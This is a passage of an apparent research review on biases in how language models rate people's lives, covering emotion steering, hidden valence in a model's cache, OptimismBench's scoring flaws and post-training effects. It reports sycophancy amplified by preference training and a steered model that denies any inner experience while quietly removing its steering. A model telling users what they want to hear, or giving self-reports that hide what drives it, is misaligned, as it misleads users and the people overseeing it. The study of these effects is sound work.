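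Preceding questions can affect people's judgments of their lives more than mood does. Lucas cites Angus Deaton's analysis of a large Gallup survey, in which people reported moderately lower life satisfaction if the interviewer had just asked them about politics. Adding one question that directed their attention back to their own lives removed the effect. The effect of earlier questions may be a better comparison than mood for a language model, because the model's input for each answer includes the earlier parts of the conversation.

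### Emotional words in a model's prompt

Researchers can look for a similar effect in models by adding an emotion to a description and leaving everything else the same. Saim and Jiang did this with moral ratings of situations from a Reddit forum where people ask others to judge their behaviour. They concentrated on 4,678 cases that people tend to disagree about. GPT-5.1 picked a positive and a negative emotion for each case and inserted them without giving a reason. The table shows the average shift in ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. In several of the model names, the number before "B" is the number of adjustable values in billions.

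| Judge | Change with a positive emotion | Change with a negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen 3 30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Four human raters | +0.20 | +0.25 |

The ratings of the two smallest models moved most in the direction of the emotion, while those of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash barely moved, so results from small models don't reliably predict how stronger ones will behave. The changes also varied a good deal around their averages. With negative emotions, the changes in Llama 3.1 8B's ratings had a standard deviation of 2.29 points, so the model often raised its rating even though its average fell.

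Part of the shift may come from the instructions. Models had to consider how much adding the emotion changed the acceptability, and to write a sentence comparing the two versions. This could have suggested that the rating ought to change. People asking for advice about a patient don't usually give such a hint, so the effect could be smaller in ordinary use.

The comparison with people is also tentative, because it rests on four raters and 100 situations. One rater followed the pattern of most models, rating actions higher when the narrator had a positive emotion and lower when the emotion was negative. Another rated actions 0.85 points higher on average when the narrator had a negative emotion. Four people who disagree this much can't show how people in general respond, but they give reason to doubt that the models were simply copying a common human habit.

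Saim and Jiang also tested whether an emotion could make a model rate an unreasonable claim above a reasonable one. In one set, a narrator expects her boyfriend to take her to dinner, either for a reasonable reason (it is their anniversary) or an unreasonable one (she cheated on him). In an illustration from the paper, reasonable claims average 5.5 and unreasonable ones 3.0 without any emotion. After a negative emotion, they average 4.0 and 4.5, a reversal that a uniform offset could not produce. Such reversals occurred in up to 20 per cent of the sets for the most affected model, but in only 3 or 4 per cent for GPT-5.1.

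The gap between reasonable and unreasonable claims also narrowed in 30 to 58 per cent of the sets when the emotion was negative. Random variation would narrow about half of the gaps, so these figures alone don't show that emotion makes a model worse at telling the claims apart. To show that, one would have to compare them with how often the gap narrows when the model rates the same claims twice without any emotion.

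### When an emotion is evidence

Some emotions moved ratings in the unexpected direction. Most of the models and all four human raters rated actions as more acceptable when the narrator expressed remorse, and the models often rated them as less acceptable when the narrator expressed relief. Saim and Jiang suggest that remorse shows the narrator knows they did wrong, and that relief suggests they had expected trouble. If so, the models were using the emotion as evidence about the narrator, which is often reasonable. With remorse and relief excluded, negative emotions lowered the average rating in all seven models, though by only 0.04 points in GPT-OSS 20B.

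A person's emotions are also evidence about how good their life is, but how far they should move a rating depends on how strongly they are connected to the person's welfare. Suppose half of the patients on a ward have a welfare of +2 and half have a welfare of −2, so that the best estimate for an unknown patient is 0. A nurse notes that one patient smiled throughout a visit. Patients with good lives do this on 80 per cent of visits, and patients with bad lives on 40 per cent. Bayes' theorem gives

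P(good life | smile) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3

and the best estimate rises to 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × (−2) = +0.67. A model that leaves its estimate at 0 has ignored evidence, and a model that raises it to +1.5 has overreacted. Now suppose that it was the nurse who smiled, because of good news from home. If that is equally likely whichever patient she is visiting, the estimate should stay at 0.

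A model therefore has to trace sadness in a conversation to its source. If the notes record that the woman with brain damage cries most afternoons, a lower rating is justified, although a doctor would also want to know whether her crying reflects distress. If her daughter writes that she can't bear to see her mother like this, the daughter's sadness is weaker evidence. She may have noticed something that the staff missed, but healthy people also tend to expect illness to feel worse than it does. If the daughter mentions that her dog died this morning, her sadness about the dog isn't evidence about her mother's life, and a model that lowers its rating because of it has a mood-congruent bias.

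When people ask about their own lives, the sources are harder to separate. A man who writes late at night that everything is pointless may have a terrible life, or he may just be having a terrible evening. Eid and Diener's results suggest that a person's mood can change a great deal while their view of their life stays much the same. A model should therefore lower its estimate of how well his evening is going by more than its estimate of how well his life is going, unless he has been writing like this for months.

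Saim and Jiang's experiment can't show whether models make these distinctions, because every emotion belonged to the narrator of the action the model was judging. A comparable experiment on lives would need to put the same emotion in several places, such as the patient's notes, a relative's account of her, and a remark about something else.

### Emotion vectors and preferences

Activation steering can test for a similar effect without any emotional words in the prompt. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call emotion vectors, patterns of activity that represent particular emotions, in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

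To find them, the team had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" or "desperate". They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed each story, skipping the opening, where the emotion might not yet be clear. For each emotion, they averaged the activity across its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. The result for "sad", for example, should be the activity that distinguishes sad stories from stories about other emotions.

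The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional vocabulary. The team gave the model a sentence about taking a painkiller and changed only the number of milligrams, from a safe amount to a dangerous one. Activity along the emotion vectors changed with the dose. The "sad" vector became more active when a user wrote that their dog had died that morning.

The team next tested whether the vectors affect what the model prefers. They wrote 64 activities and asked the model which of two it would rather do, for every pair in both orders. They turned the answers into Elo scores, which are best known from chess, so an activity gained points when the model chose it over another. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

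They then added an emotion vector while the model was reading half of the activities, and left the other half alone. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the affected activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. In the standard Elo formula, the chance of winning against an opponent whose score is *d* points lower is

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If the model rates two activities equally, it would choose one with "blissful" added about 77 per cent of the time, and one with "hostile" added about 15 per cent of the time. The effect is much smaller when the model already strongly prefers one activity. For example, if defrauding elderly people gained 212 points, the chance that the model would choose it over formatting tables would rise only from about 1 per cent to 3 per cent. By analogy, steering might often change which of two similar lives a model rates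 higher, but rarely make it prefer a life of agony to a pleasant one.

Adding a vector to the words that describe one option is different from putting the model in a mood, which would affect both options and might leave the choice between them unchanged. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that the assistant has an emotional state that persists in the model's activity from one word to the next. The vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant to the text at that point. But the model can use earlier parts of a conversation, so a sad passage could still influence a rating several pages later.

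The model also uses the same vectors for different people. The "sad" vector can be active when either a patient or a user is sad, so the model needs other information to track whose sadness it is. If it fails to track this, the user's sadness about the dog could make it judge the patient's life as worse.

### A valence with no visible trace

Berg and Kaiser tested whether a positive or negative valence pattern can keep influencing a model after they stop adding it. They used seven models and two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. In each session, the model "visited" each zone six times and wrote a few sentences about being there. Berg and Kaiser added the pattern only during visits to one of the zones. They then stopped adding it and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in.

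The models tended to choose a zone if the added pattern was positive and avoid it if the pattern was negative. This isn't surprising, because steering had changed what they wrote. One passage written under negative steering described a terrifying silence and lengthening shadows, an obvious reason for a model reading it back to avoid that zone.

To rule out this explanation, Berg and Kaiser ran a second experiment using the model's short-term store of results, called the key-value cache. As a model reads, it saves the results of some of its calculations on each piece of text and uses them when it produces later text. The experiment had three steps:

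1. The model wrote all its passages about both zones without any steering.
2. It processed the same passages again, and Berg and Kaiser added the valence pattern only during those about one of the zones. The words stayed the same, but the stored results for that zone changed.
3. With the steering off, the model chose a zone.

They measured the strength of the preference as

margin = log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone)

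A margin of 0 means the model is equally likely to choose either zone, and a margin of 1 means it is about 2.7 times as likely to choose the steered one. Subtracting the margin for the same visible text without steering leaves the effect of the hidden pattern. The more positive the pattern, the more the models favoured the steered zone. The effect was robust in all seven models except Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B. Random patterns of the same strength had much smaller effects.

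Berg and Kaiser also asked the models which zone they would rather avoid. In every model that had shown the effect, a positive pattern made the model less likely to name the steered zone. This shows that steering had not simply made the zone's name more likely in any answer.

When Berg and Kaiser asked the steered models to repeat the first passage about a zone word for word, most did so about as accurately as without steering, though two became noticeably worse under stronger steering. Steering could therefore change a preference without making the text unavailable. This is more like mood as information than like Bower's theory, in which mood changes what comes to mind. But the resemblance is loose, because steering might still have affected which parts of the passage the models considered, even when they could repeat it on request.

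### Whose valence it is

In those experiments the model visited the zones, so the pattern could have marked either the place or the model's supposed experience of it. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that a woman called Maya made the visits instead. In the three models they tested, steering her visits changed the model's own choice about as much as steering its own visits had. They also asked the models which zone would appeal to Sam, who had visited neither. The hidden pattern changed these predictions at least as much as it changed the models' choices for themselves.

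Sam could not have known anything about the zones, so he had no reason to prefer one. The models seem to have treated the pattern as a fact about the place that would matter to anyone. This finding is the most relevant to judgments about other people's lives, because it means a hidden pattern can change a model's estimate of what is good for someone else. If such a pattern became associated with a care home or a treatment, a model might overestimate how much every patient would like it.

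The zones were meaningless, though, so the model had no facts to weigh against the pattern. A patient's notes contain many facts, and a model reading them might give a hidden pattern much less weight. Berg and Kaiser also added the pattern artificially. A user's message about a dead dog may produce a much weaker pattern than their steering did, or none that affects how the model reads a patient's notes.

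They tested versions of OLMo 2 32B saved at different stages of training to see when the effect appears. The link between hidden valence and choice was almost absent in the base model and still small after training on example answers. Most of it emerged during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between answers. The base model already had the valence pattern, so this training seems to have connected an existing pattern to the model's choices. This result comes from one family of models, and other developers' training may have a different effect.

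A further experiment on OLMo 2 suggests that asking a model about its state is a poor way to detect such influences. Berg and Kaiser gave the model a tool that removed whatever steering was active, without telling it what the steering did. The model used the tool on about 35 per cent of turns under strong negative steering, but on 4 to 5 per cent under positive steering and about 7 per cent under random patterns. In one turn, it wrote that as an AI it had no personal experiences, and also used the tool. The denial may be true, but nobody could tell from it that a negative pattern was affecting the model's behaviour.

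### What would count as mood-congruent bias in a model

A test for mood-congruent bias in a model doesn't need to assume that the model feels anything. It can compare ratings of the same lives while something irrelevant to those lives changes. Let *W* be a person's welfare, *D* the description of their life, and *C* the context, which could be another part of the conversation or a pattern that a researcher adds to the model's activity. The context is irrelevant if it would make no difference to the best estimate of the person's welfare:

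E(W | D, C) = E(W | D)

A model has a mood-congruent bias if it rates the same lives higher, on average, when an irrelevant context is positive than when it is negative:

bias = average of [rating(D, positive C) − rating(D, negative C)]

Suppose a model rates 100 lives at 5.6 on average after the user mentions a friend's wedding and at 5.1 after the user mentions a friend's funeral, a bias of 0.5 points. If it rates the same lives 5.5 on average after a neutral remark, most of the bias comes from mentioning the funeral. If all the ratings drop by about the same amount, mentioning the funeral has produced an offset. If the ratings of good lives drop and those of bad lives hardly move, it has also produced compression.

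The tester needs ratings of single lives as well as choices between lives, because mentioning a funeral at the start of a conversation might lower the ratings of two patients' lives equally and leave the choice between them unchanged.

The wording of the question also matters. If a positive context raises the answer to "How good is this life?", it should lower the answer to "How bad is this life?". If it raises both, the model may only be giving higher numbers. Schwarz and Clore discuss a similar case in people. Someone who feels happy may conclude that a sad story failed to make them sad, so a positive feeling can lead to a low answer when the question is about sadness.

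A change of tone alone does not show that a user's mood has changed a model's judgment. If a model replies more gently to a bereaved user but gives a patient's life the same rating for the same reasons, it has responded to the user's feelings without letting them affect its judgment. Leaving out the patient's pain to spare the user would be different, because the user might then form a false picture of the patient's life even though the model's rating had not changed.

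Researchers could also adapt the soundproof-room experiment by telling the model that the funeral has nothing to do with the patient. If the bias disappears, the model can disregard the context when told it is irrelevant. This wouldn't show that the model had treated the sadness as a reaction to the patient's life, as mood-as-information theory proposes people do, because the reminder might reveal what answer the tester wants. The test would still be useful, because a hospital could add the reminder to every request if it works.

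The hardest part is choosing a context that really is irrelevant. For the woman with brain damage, a test could keep her notes the same and change only the daughter's news about her dog. It shouldn't change how the daughter feels about her mother's condition, because a daughter who visits every day may know something that isn't in the notes.

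## What training builds into a model's judgments

A model might rate lives too high or too low in every conversation, whatever good or bad news the user has just shared. In the earlier equation for ratings, *a* would then differ from zero even in a neutral context. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant news wouldn't remove this error. It could come from the text the model learned from, the people who compared its answers, or the character its developer wanted it to have.

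### Positive words and negative headlines

People use more positive words than negative ones. Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2011), in *Positivity of the English language*, found this for more than 10,000 common English words. Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, extended the work to ten languages. They took the most common words from 24 collections of text, including books, news, tweets, subtitles and song lyrics, and paid native speakers to rate how each word made them feel, from 1 (saddest) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (happiest). The median word scored above 5 in all 24 collections. Rare words were almost as positive as common ones.

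But people rated these words one at a time. "I was happy until I fell ill" describes a misfortune, though it contains a very positive word. Dodds and colleagues warn that a surplus of positive words doesn't make every text positive. Parts of *Moby Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* score below neutral on their measure.

In *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines*, Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt (2022) used a language model to label 23 million headlines from 47 popular American outlets as positive or negative, and found that headlines grew more negative between 2000 and 2019. The model's labels matched human ones 75 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 80 per cent of the time. Editors have a commercial reason to prefer bad news. In randomised experiments reported in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, each negative word in a headline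 of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, and positive words lowered it. Complaint forums presumably lean negative too, since most people visit them to report problems.

None of this determines how a model judges a particular life, because the judgment also depends on the prompt. A prompt that looks like hospital notes makes the model more likely to produce what people write after hospital notes. A general surplus of positive words would raise its rating of the woman with brain damage only if writing about people like her also has that surplus.

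### How OptimismBench works

Cho and Koshiyama tried to measure a standing tilt directly. They wrote 60 short scenarios about exams, businesses, household tasks, health habits, public policy and work projects. In one, a person has started exercising at home three times a week, and the first two weeks have gone well, but their schedule sometimes changes. The model separately estimates the chances that this person will and won't still be exercising regularly some time later. If *S* and *F* are these two answers in per cent, then

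OptimismBench score = S − (100 − F) = S + F − 100

Each model answered each question five to ten times, and its scores were averaged over all the scenarios. The averages for the 16 models ranged from +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash to −7.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) was the only other model below zero. When a scenario stated the probability, such as a graduate school's 25 per cent admission rate, every model repeated it correctly and scored zero, so the non-zero scores appear when a model has to work out a probability for itself.

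The earlier example of the exam candidate showed that a positive score needn't mean optimism. In fact, the score can't measure optimism at all.

### Why the score can't show optimism

Let *p* be the true chance of success. Any pair of answers can then be written as

S = p + t + k

F = (100 − p) − t + k

Here *t* is the model's tilt towards success, which is what people normally mean by optimism. The other term, *k*, is the amount by which the model overrates whichever outcome the question names. Adding the two lines gives

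S + F − 100 = 2k

The tilt has cancelled out. However optimistic or pessimistic a model is, its score depends only on *k*. Four invented models show the consequences for a scenario where the true chance of success is 50 per cent:

| | Success | Failure | Tilt (t) | Overrating of the named outcome (k) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very optimistic, consistent | 70 | 30 | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| Very pessimistic, consistent | 30 | 70 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
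| No tilt, inconsistent | 55 | 55 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Pessimistic, inconsistent | 45 | 65 | −10 | +5 | +10 |

Swapping every model's two answers would not change the score. It measures incoherence, meaning that a model's two answers can't both be right. Its sign shows whether the answers add up to too much or too little.

Incoherence of this kind still matters for judgments about lives. Suppose a model overestimates the probability of whichever outcome the question names by five percentage points, and a patient is equally likely to have a good life or a bad one. The model would answer 55 per cent whether it was asked for the chance that her life is good or the chance that it is bad. A hospital whose standard form is worded in terms of suffering would therefore get estimates that are too pessimistic, while one whose form is worded in terms of quality of life would get estimates that are too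 optimistic.

### What the two components add

Cho and Koshiyama also report the average answers to the success and failure questions separately, for six models and a smaller set of runs:

| Model | Average for success | Average for failure | Success minus failure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +1.5 | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | −1.3 | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | −6.6 | +6.1 |
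| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +2.6 | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | −7.5 | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −5.5 | −7.7 |

Three of the five models with positive scores rated failure as more likely than success. Gemini Pro 3.1's ratings leaned further towards failure than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, although Cho and Koshiyama class Gemini as optimistic and Claude as pessimistic.

Subtracting the answers isolates the tilt, up to the unknown true chance:

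(S − F + 100) / 2 = p + t

Nobody knows *p* for these scenarios, because the people in them are invented. But all six models answered the same questions, so *p* cancels out when we compare any two of them. By this measure, Gemini Flash 3 was the most optimistic and Gemini Pro 3.1 the least, and their tilts differed by about 5 points. The six models' OptimismBench scores span more than 20 points, so most of the difference between them comes from something other than optimism.

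Even the separate averages for success and failure can't show which model is right. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that Claude Sonnet 4.6 underestimates opportunities and is nearly accurate about risks, because its average is well below 50 for success and close to 50 for failure. They therefore say its pessimism is not depressive realism. But 50 is only the middle of the scale. If 43 per cent of such ventures really succeed, Sonnet's answers about success are right on average, and its answers about failure are about 8 points too low.

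The same problem affects their test for flattery. They changed the person in the scenario from a stranger to "you" or to a close friend, found that the score moved by less than 2 points, and concluded that flattery wasn't responsible. But a flattering model might well raise its estimate of the user's chance of success by 10 points and lower its estimate of the chance of failure by 10, which would leave its score unchanged.

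Several of Cho and Koshiyama's findings hold whether or not the score measures optimism. The spread in scores between models was 4.7 times as large as the spread between languages for the same model. Average scores by language ranged only from 6.5 in Korean to about 8 in Spanish and Russian. They take this as a sign that models don't inherit the differences in positivity that Dodds and colleagues found between languages, though a score that cancels out optimism is a weak test of that.

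Researchers also tested whether models raise their estimates in scenarios where the evidence gets stronger over four steps. In English, the five models tested moved their estimates the wrong way in 28 to 33 per cent of cases. The test has a clear right answer, and the result is worrying for judgments about lives. A model that sometimes lowers an estimate when the evidence for it gets stronger might also lower its rating of a patient's life after reading that she has begun to enjoy her meals.

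### Before and after post-training

To find the source of the incoherence, Cho and Koshiyama put the same questions to 11 base models and to the assistants developers made from them.

| Model | Score of base model | Score of assistant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
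| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered the score in all five of Alibaba's Qwen models and raised it in all four of Meta's Llama models. Post-training can therefore greatly change how a model answers paired questions, and different developers' methods shift the score in different directions. It brought the average closer to zero in five of the 11 pairs and moved it further from zero in the other six.

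We don't know whether training made any of these models more optimistic, because Cho and Koshiyama don't report the two components for the pairs. A rise of 20 points could mean that the assistant overrates success, failure, or both. The base models are also hard to question, since they haven't been trained to answer. Only 11 per cent of the Mistral base model's replies were usable, compared with about 60 per cent of those from the two larger Llama base models. The five Qwen models all come from one company, so they are closer to one example of a training method than to five.

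In a last experiment, Cho and Koshiyama tested whether a warning helps. They told GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, a change they report as 3.6 points. They compare this with the model's score of +10 and say the warning removed about a third of the bias.

The mean and the score are different quantities. If the mean covered success and failure questions equally, a fall of 3.6 points would lower the score by 7.2. The mean must cover some other mix of answers, though, because with an equal mix a starting mean of 49.5 would imply a score of −1, not +10. The experiment shows that GPT-5.4 gave somewhat lower numbers after the warning, but not how much incoherence was left or whether the estimates became more accurate. Lowering every number, including the chance of failure,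 would be the wrong response to a warning about optimism.

### Gains that feel stronger than losses

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how outcomes would feel, which is closer to valence than OptimismBench's questions about what will happen. They told models to imagine winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 in a guessing game and to rate the feeling from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Each outcome came in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't compare it with the others.

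Eight of the nine assistants rated gains more strongly than equal losses. The ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, did so only for amounts above about £2. Gemini 3 Flash rated large wins about +50 and large losses about −25. People who do the same task rate gains and losses about equally, but they usually give losses more weight when choosing between gambles.

The amount of money made surprisingly little difference to these ratings. Marks and Vollberg fitted curves of the form

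feeling = β × amount^ρ

with separate values for gains and losses. If ρ is 1, ten times the money produces ten times the feeling. In GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, the two models they studied most closely, ρ was between about 0.16 and 0.20. At 0.2, winning £10 feels only 1.6 times as good as winning £1.

Both patterns could distort a judgment about a life if a model rated the life's events one by one and added up the ratings. Suppose a man has two large financial gains and three equally large losses in a month. With Gemini 3 Flash's ratings for money, the total would be 2 × 50 − 3 × 25 = +25, so a month with more bad than good would be rated good. The low ρ could also make a few minor irritations outweigh a disaster. If a disaster is ten times as bad as an irritation but the model rates it only 1.6 times as bad, two irritations would count for more than the disaster.

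Rating all the outcomes in a single list largely removed both effects in GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5. The value of ρ rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. The difference between gains and losses disappeared in GPT-5 nano and reversed slightly in Kimi K2.5, where losses counted for more. Showing the models their own earlier ratings had a weaker effect. Asking for a list also changes the format of the answer, which might itself lead a model to spread out its ratings. The other seven assistants did not rate outcomes in a list. The results were similar when the money came from rising and falling share prices.

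The models' choices between gambles and certain amounts also showed little asymmetry between gains and losses. Marks and Vollberg point out that a choice always involves a comparison, so this fits the results for lists. A model may have no fixed rate at which good offsets bad, and may work one out from whatever else it is shown.

The asymmetry also appeared in a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, which rated a £5 win at about +41 and a £5 loss at about −32, so post-training can't be the whole explanation. The evidence is thin, because the provider withdrew the model before the main experiment and the results come from an earlier version of the experiment with slightly different prompts. Marks and Vollberg suggest that models may have picked up the surplus of positive words in human language, but nobody has traced the asymmetry to a model's training text.

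All of these ratings were in the first person, about small sums of money. A model that describes its own imagined losses mildly might still describe a patient's pain as severe.

### A gloomier default

Sofroniew and colleagues found a change in the other direction. They compared the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the finished assistant, using the same emotion vectors (patterns of activity derived from stories) for both. They gave both versions a mix of neutral and emotionally difficult questions and measured each vector just before the reply began.

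Post-training made the assistant's default both more negative and more subdued. The vectors for "brooding", "gloomy", "sad", "reflective" and "vulnerable" were more active than in the base model. Those for "enthusiastic", "playful" and "exuberant" were less active, but so were those for "spiteful" and "obstinate".

The changes were much the same for neutral and difficult prompts (correlation 0.90), though somewhat larger for difficult ones. An offset inside a model would appear as a shift like this, which hardly depends on the subject. The shift modified an existing pattern, since each prompt still activated similar emotions in the finished assistant and the base model.

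One prompt called the model basically perfect. The base version thanked the user and mentioned its limitations, while the finished assistant replied that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training against flattery and hostility may have produced the assistant's more sober default. If so, training may have changed how the assistant talks to people without changing how it judges their lives.

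Two of their other results support the same conclusion. The differences were larger in the later stages of the model's processing, which seem to reflect the tone of the reply it is about to write. The base model and the finished assistant also had mostly the same preferences among activities, though the assistant's preference for unsafe ones was weaker. However, artificially adding emotion vectors changed the assistant's preferences, so a permanent shift in the same vectors might have some effect. Having both versions rate the same lives would settle the question for this model.

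Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later model from the same company, has a negative OptimismBench score, but that score doesn't measure pessimism, so it isn't clearly related to this result. The more direct comparison of success and failure puts Sonnet 4.6 close to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1.

Post-training can also weaken both positive and negative emotion in a model's writing, moving it towards neutral. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) reports that training on people's preferences weakened the sentiment of models' summaries by 25 to 40 per cent, depending on the method. If a model summarised a patient's notes before judging her life, the summary could make a very good or very bad life look more ordinary than the notes do.

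### Suffering against happiness

A model could also skew its judgments by giving suffering more weight than happiness. Suppose the good in a woman's life is worth 6 and the bad is worth 4. Weighted equally, her life comes out at +2. If the model counts suffering double, it comes out at 6 − 8 = −2. Some philosophers defend this extra weight, so it wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, but anyone relying on the model would want to know about it.

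No study with a published method appears to have tested whether models prioritize preventing suffering over creating an equal amount of happiness. Raisonne's *Do LLMs prefer negative utilitarianism?*, an undated, unsigned web page, claims that four models chose to reduce suffering in 71 to 88 per cent of trials. It doesn't name the models or print the questions, so the figures can't count as evidence.

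Published experiments are closely related to the question but don't answer it. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reproduces the wording of one game, in which a model picks a number from 1 to 3 and receives that many points, but picking 3 also brings a "momentary feeling of pain" of a stated intensity. Avoiding the pain means giving up a point. In the pleasure version of an earlier study, picking 2 brought pleasure, so gaining the pleasure also meant giving up a point. According to *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), most of the models in that study gave up points more readily to avoid pain than to gain pleasure, but GPT-4o gave up points for pleasure in both versions of the scale and to avoid pain in only one.

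This is weak evidence about how models weigh other people's lives. The pain and pleasure were supposed to be the model's own, and a model may react to the word "pain" because its training discourages anything that sounds harmful. Pain at 5 out of 10 also may not be as bad as pleasure at 5 out of 10 is good.

*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) estimated how much money a model would require before accepting pain, hunger or lost time on the user's behalf, taking the price at which the model accepted half the time. For pain halfway to the limit of what the user could tolerate, that price was €1 to €5 for versions of Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude and almost €150 for GPT-4o, while Mixtral refused at any price. Without matching prices for pleasure, we can't tell whether the models with higher prices give extra weight to suffering or value money less.

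Moral benchmarks measure other judgments. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025), for example, gave 15 models dilemmas about harming some people to help others and about caring equally for strangers. A model's answers to these dilemmas need not show how it compares an hour of agony with an hour of joy.

### Text, raters and character

The best evidence that pretraining contributes is the base model that rated gains more strongly than losses. But there is no sign that pretraining tilts all models the same way. The base models in OptimismBench scored from −33.7 to +16.1, though they presumably learned from broadly similar kinds of text.

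Earlier assistants may also have shaped a base model's training text. According to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), Alibaba used assistant models to filter the text for Qwen2.5 and to write some of it. Habits from one generation's post-training could therefore appear in the next generation's base model, and a researcher comparing that base model with the assistant built from it would wrongly attribute them to human writing.

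The raters who compare a model's answers could have a large effect even if their preferences are slight. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how this happens with sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Developers turn raters' comparisons into a reward and train the model to increase it. If answers that agree with the user get a higher reward on average than answers that don't, training makes agreement more common.

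The same reasoning applies to cheerful answers. Suppose a base model calls a certain life good half the time, and raters prefer the cheerful answer in 60 per cent of comparisons. In the standard form of this training, if the answers are otherwise alike,

odds after training = odds before × (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

where β controls how strongly the developer holds the model to its earlier behaviour. With β = 1, the model ends up calling the life good 60 per cent of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.1, it does so 98 per cent of the time. A mild preference among raters has become a near certainty in the model.

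The direction of the bias from post-training depends on which answers raters prefer, and their preferences may vary with the life being judged. They might reward a hopeful answer about a man with a broken leg but find the same tone callous in an answer about a dying child. Post-training would then make the model too positive about mild misfortune and too negative about severe illness, rather than shifting all its judgments by the same amount.

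Raters may also reward agreement with whoever is asking. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* found that base models almost never followed hints such as a suggested answer, and that the internal pattern behind following hints was three to five times as strong in assistants. If most relatives who ask about patients like the woman with brain damage are in despair, an assistant that follows their hints will give gloomy answers on average, even if it has no gloomy tendency of its own.

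Post-training has introduced other unintended biases. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports a comparison of Llama 3.1 versions in which the chatbot version favoured inaction and changed its answers depending on whether the wording called for a yes or a no, while the base model did neither. A bias towards "yes" or "no" could make a model's judgment of a life depend on whether the user asks if it is worth living or not worth living.

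Developers sometimes specify optimism as part of a model's character. In its published guidelines of April 2025, OpenAI told its models to be "rationally optimistic", which it distinguished from putting a cheerful spin on things. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models against guidelines of this kind. In one test, a student who kept failing asked for a message guaranteeing success to anyone who stayed hopeful. GPT-4.1 wrote that determination alone would be enough, which broke the guideline. Since the student had asked for this, the reply may reflect obedience more than optimism. Either way, a developer's description of a model's character is poor evidence of how the model judges.

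Character training is also a plausible cause of the more sober default in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but so are raters who dislike flattery. Comparing a base model with a finished assistant can't separate the two, because all of post-training happens in between. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Qwen and Llama moved in opposite directions because Alibaba rewarded truthfulness and Meta rewarded helpfulness. Testing this would require copies of a model saved after each stage of training, like the copies of OLMo 2 that Berg and Kaiser used. For most commercial models, only the developer has these copies.

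## How close models come to what people say about their own lives

Gloomy text, cheerful raters and a developer's guidelines could push a model's judgments in different directions, and only a comparison with real lives can show their net effect. The largest comparisons test whether a model can guess how people rated their own lives in surveys, which is not quite the same as judging whether those lives are good.

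### Predicting a stranger's satisfaction

Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 64,000 people from the World Values Survey, 1,000 from each country. They turned each person's answers on topics such as health, income, education, work and sense of freedom into a short profile. Then they asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B how satisfied that person was with life.

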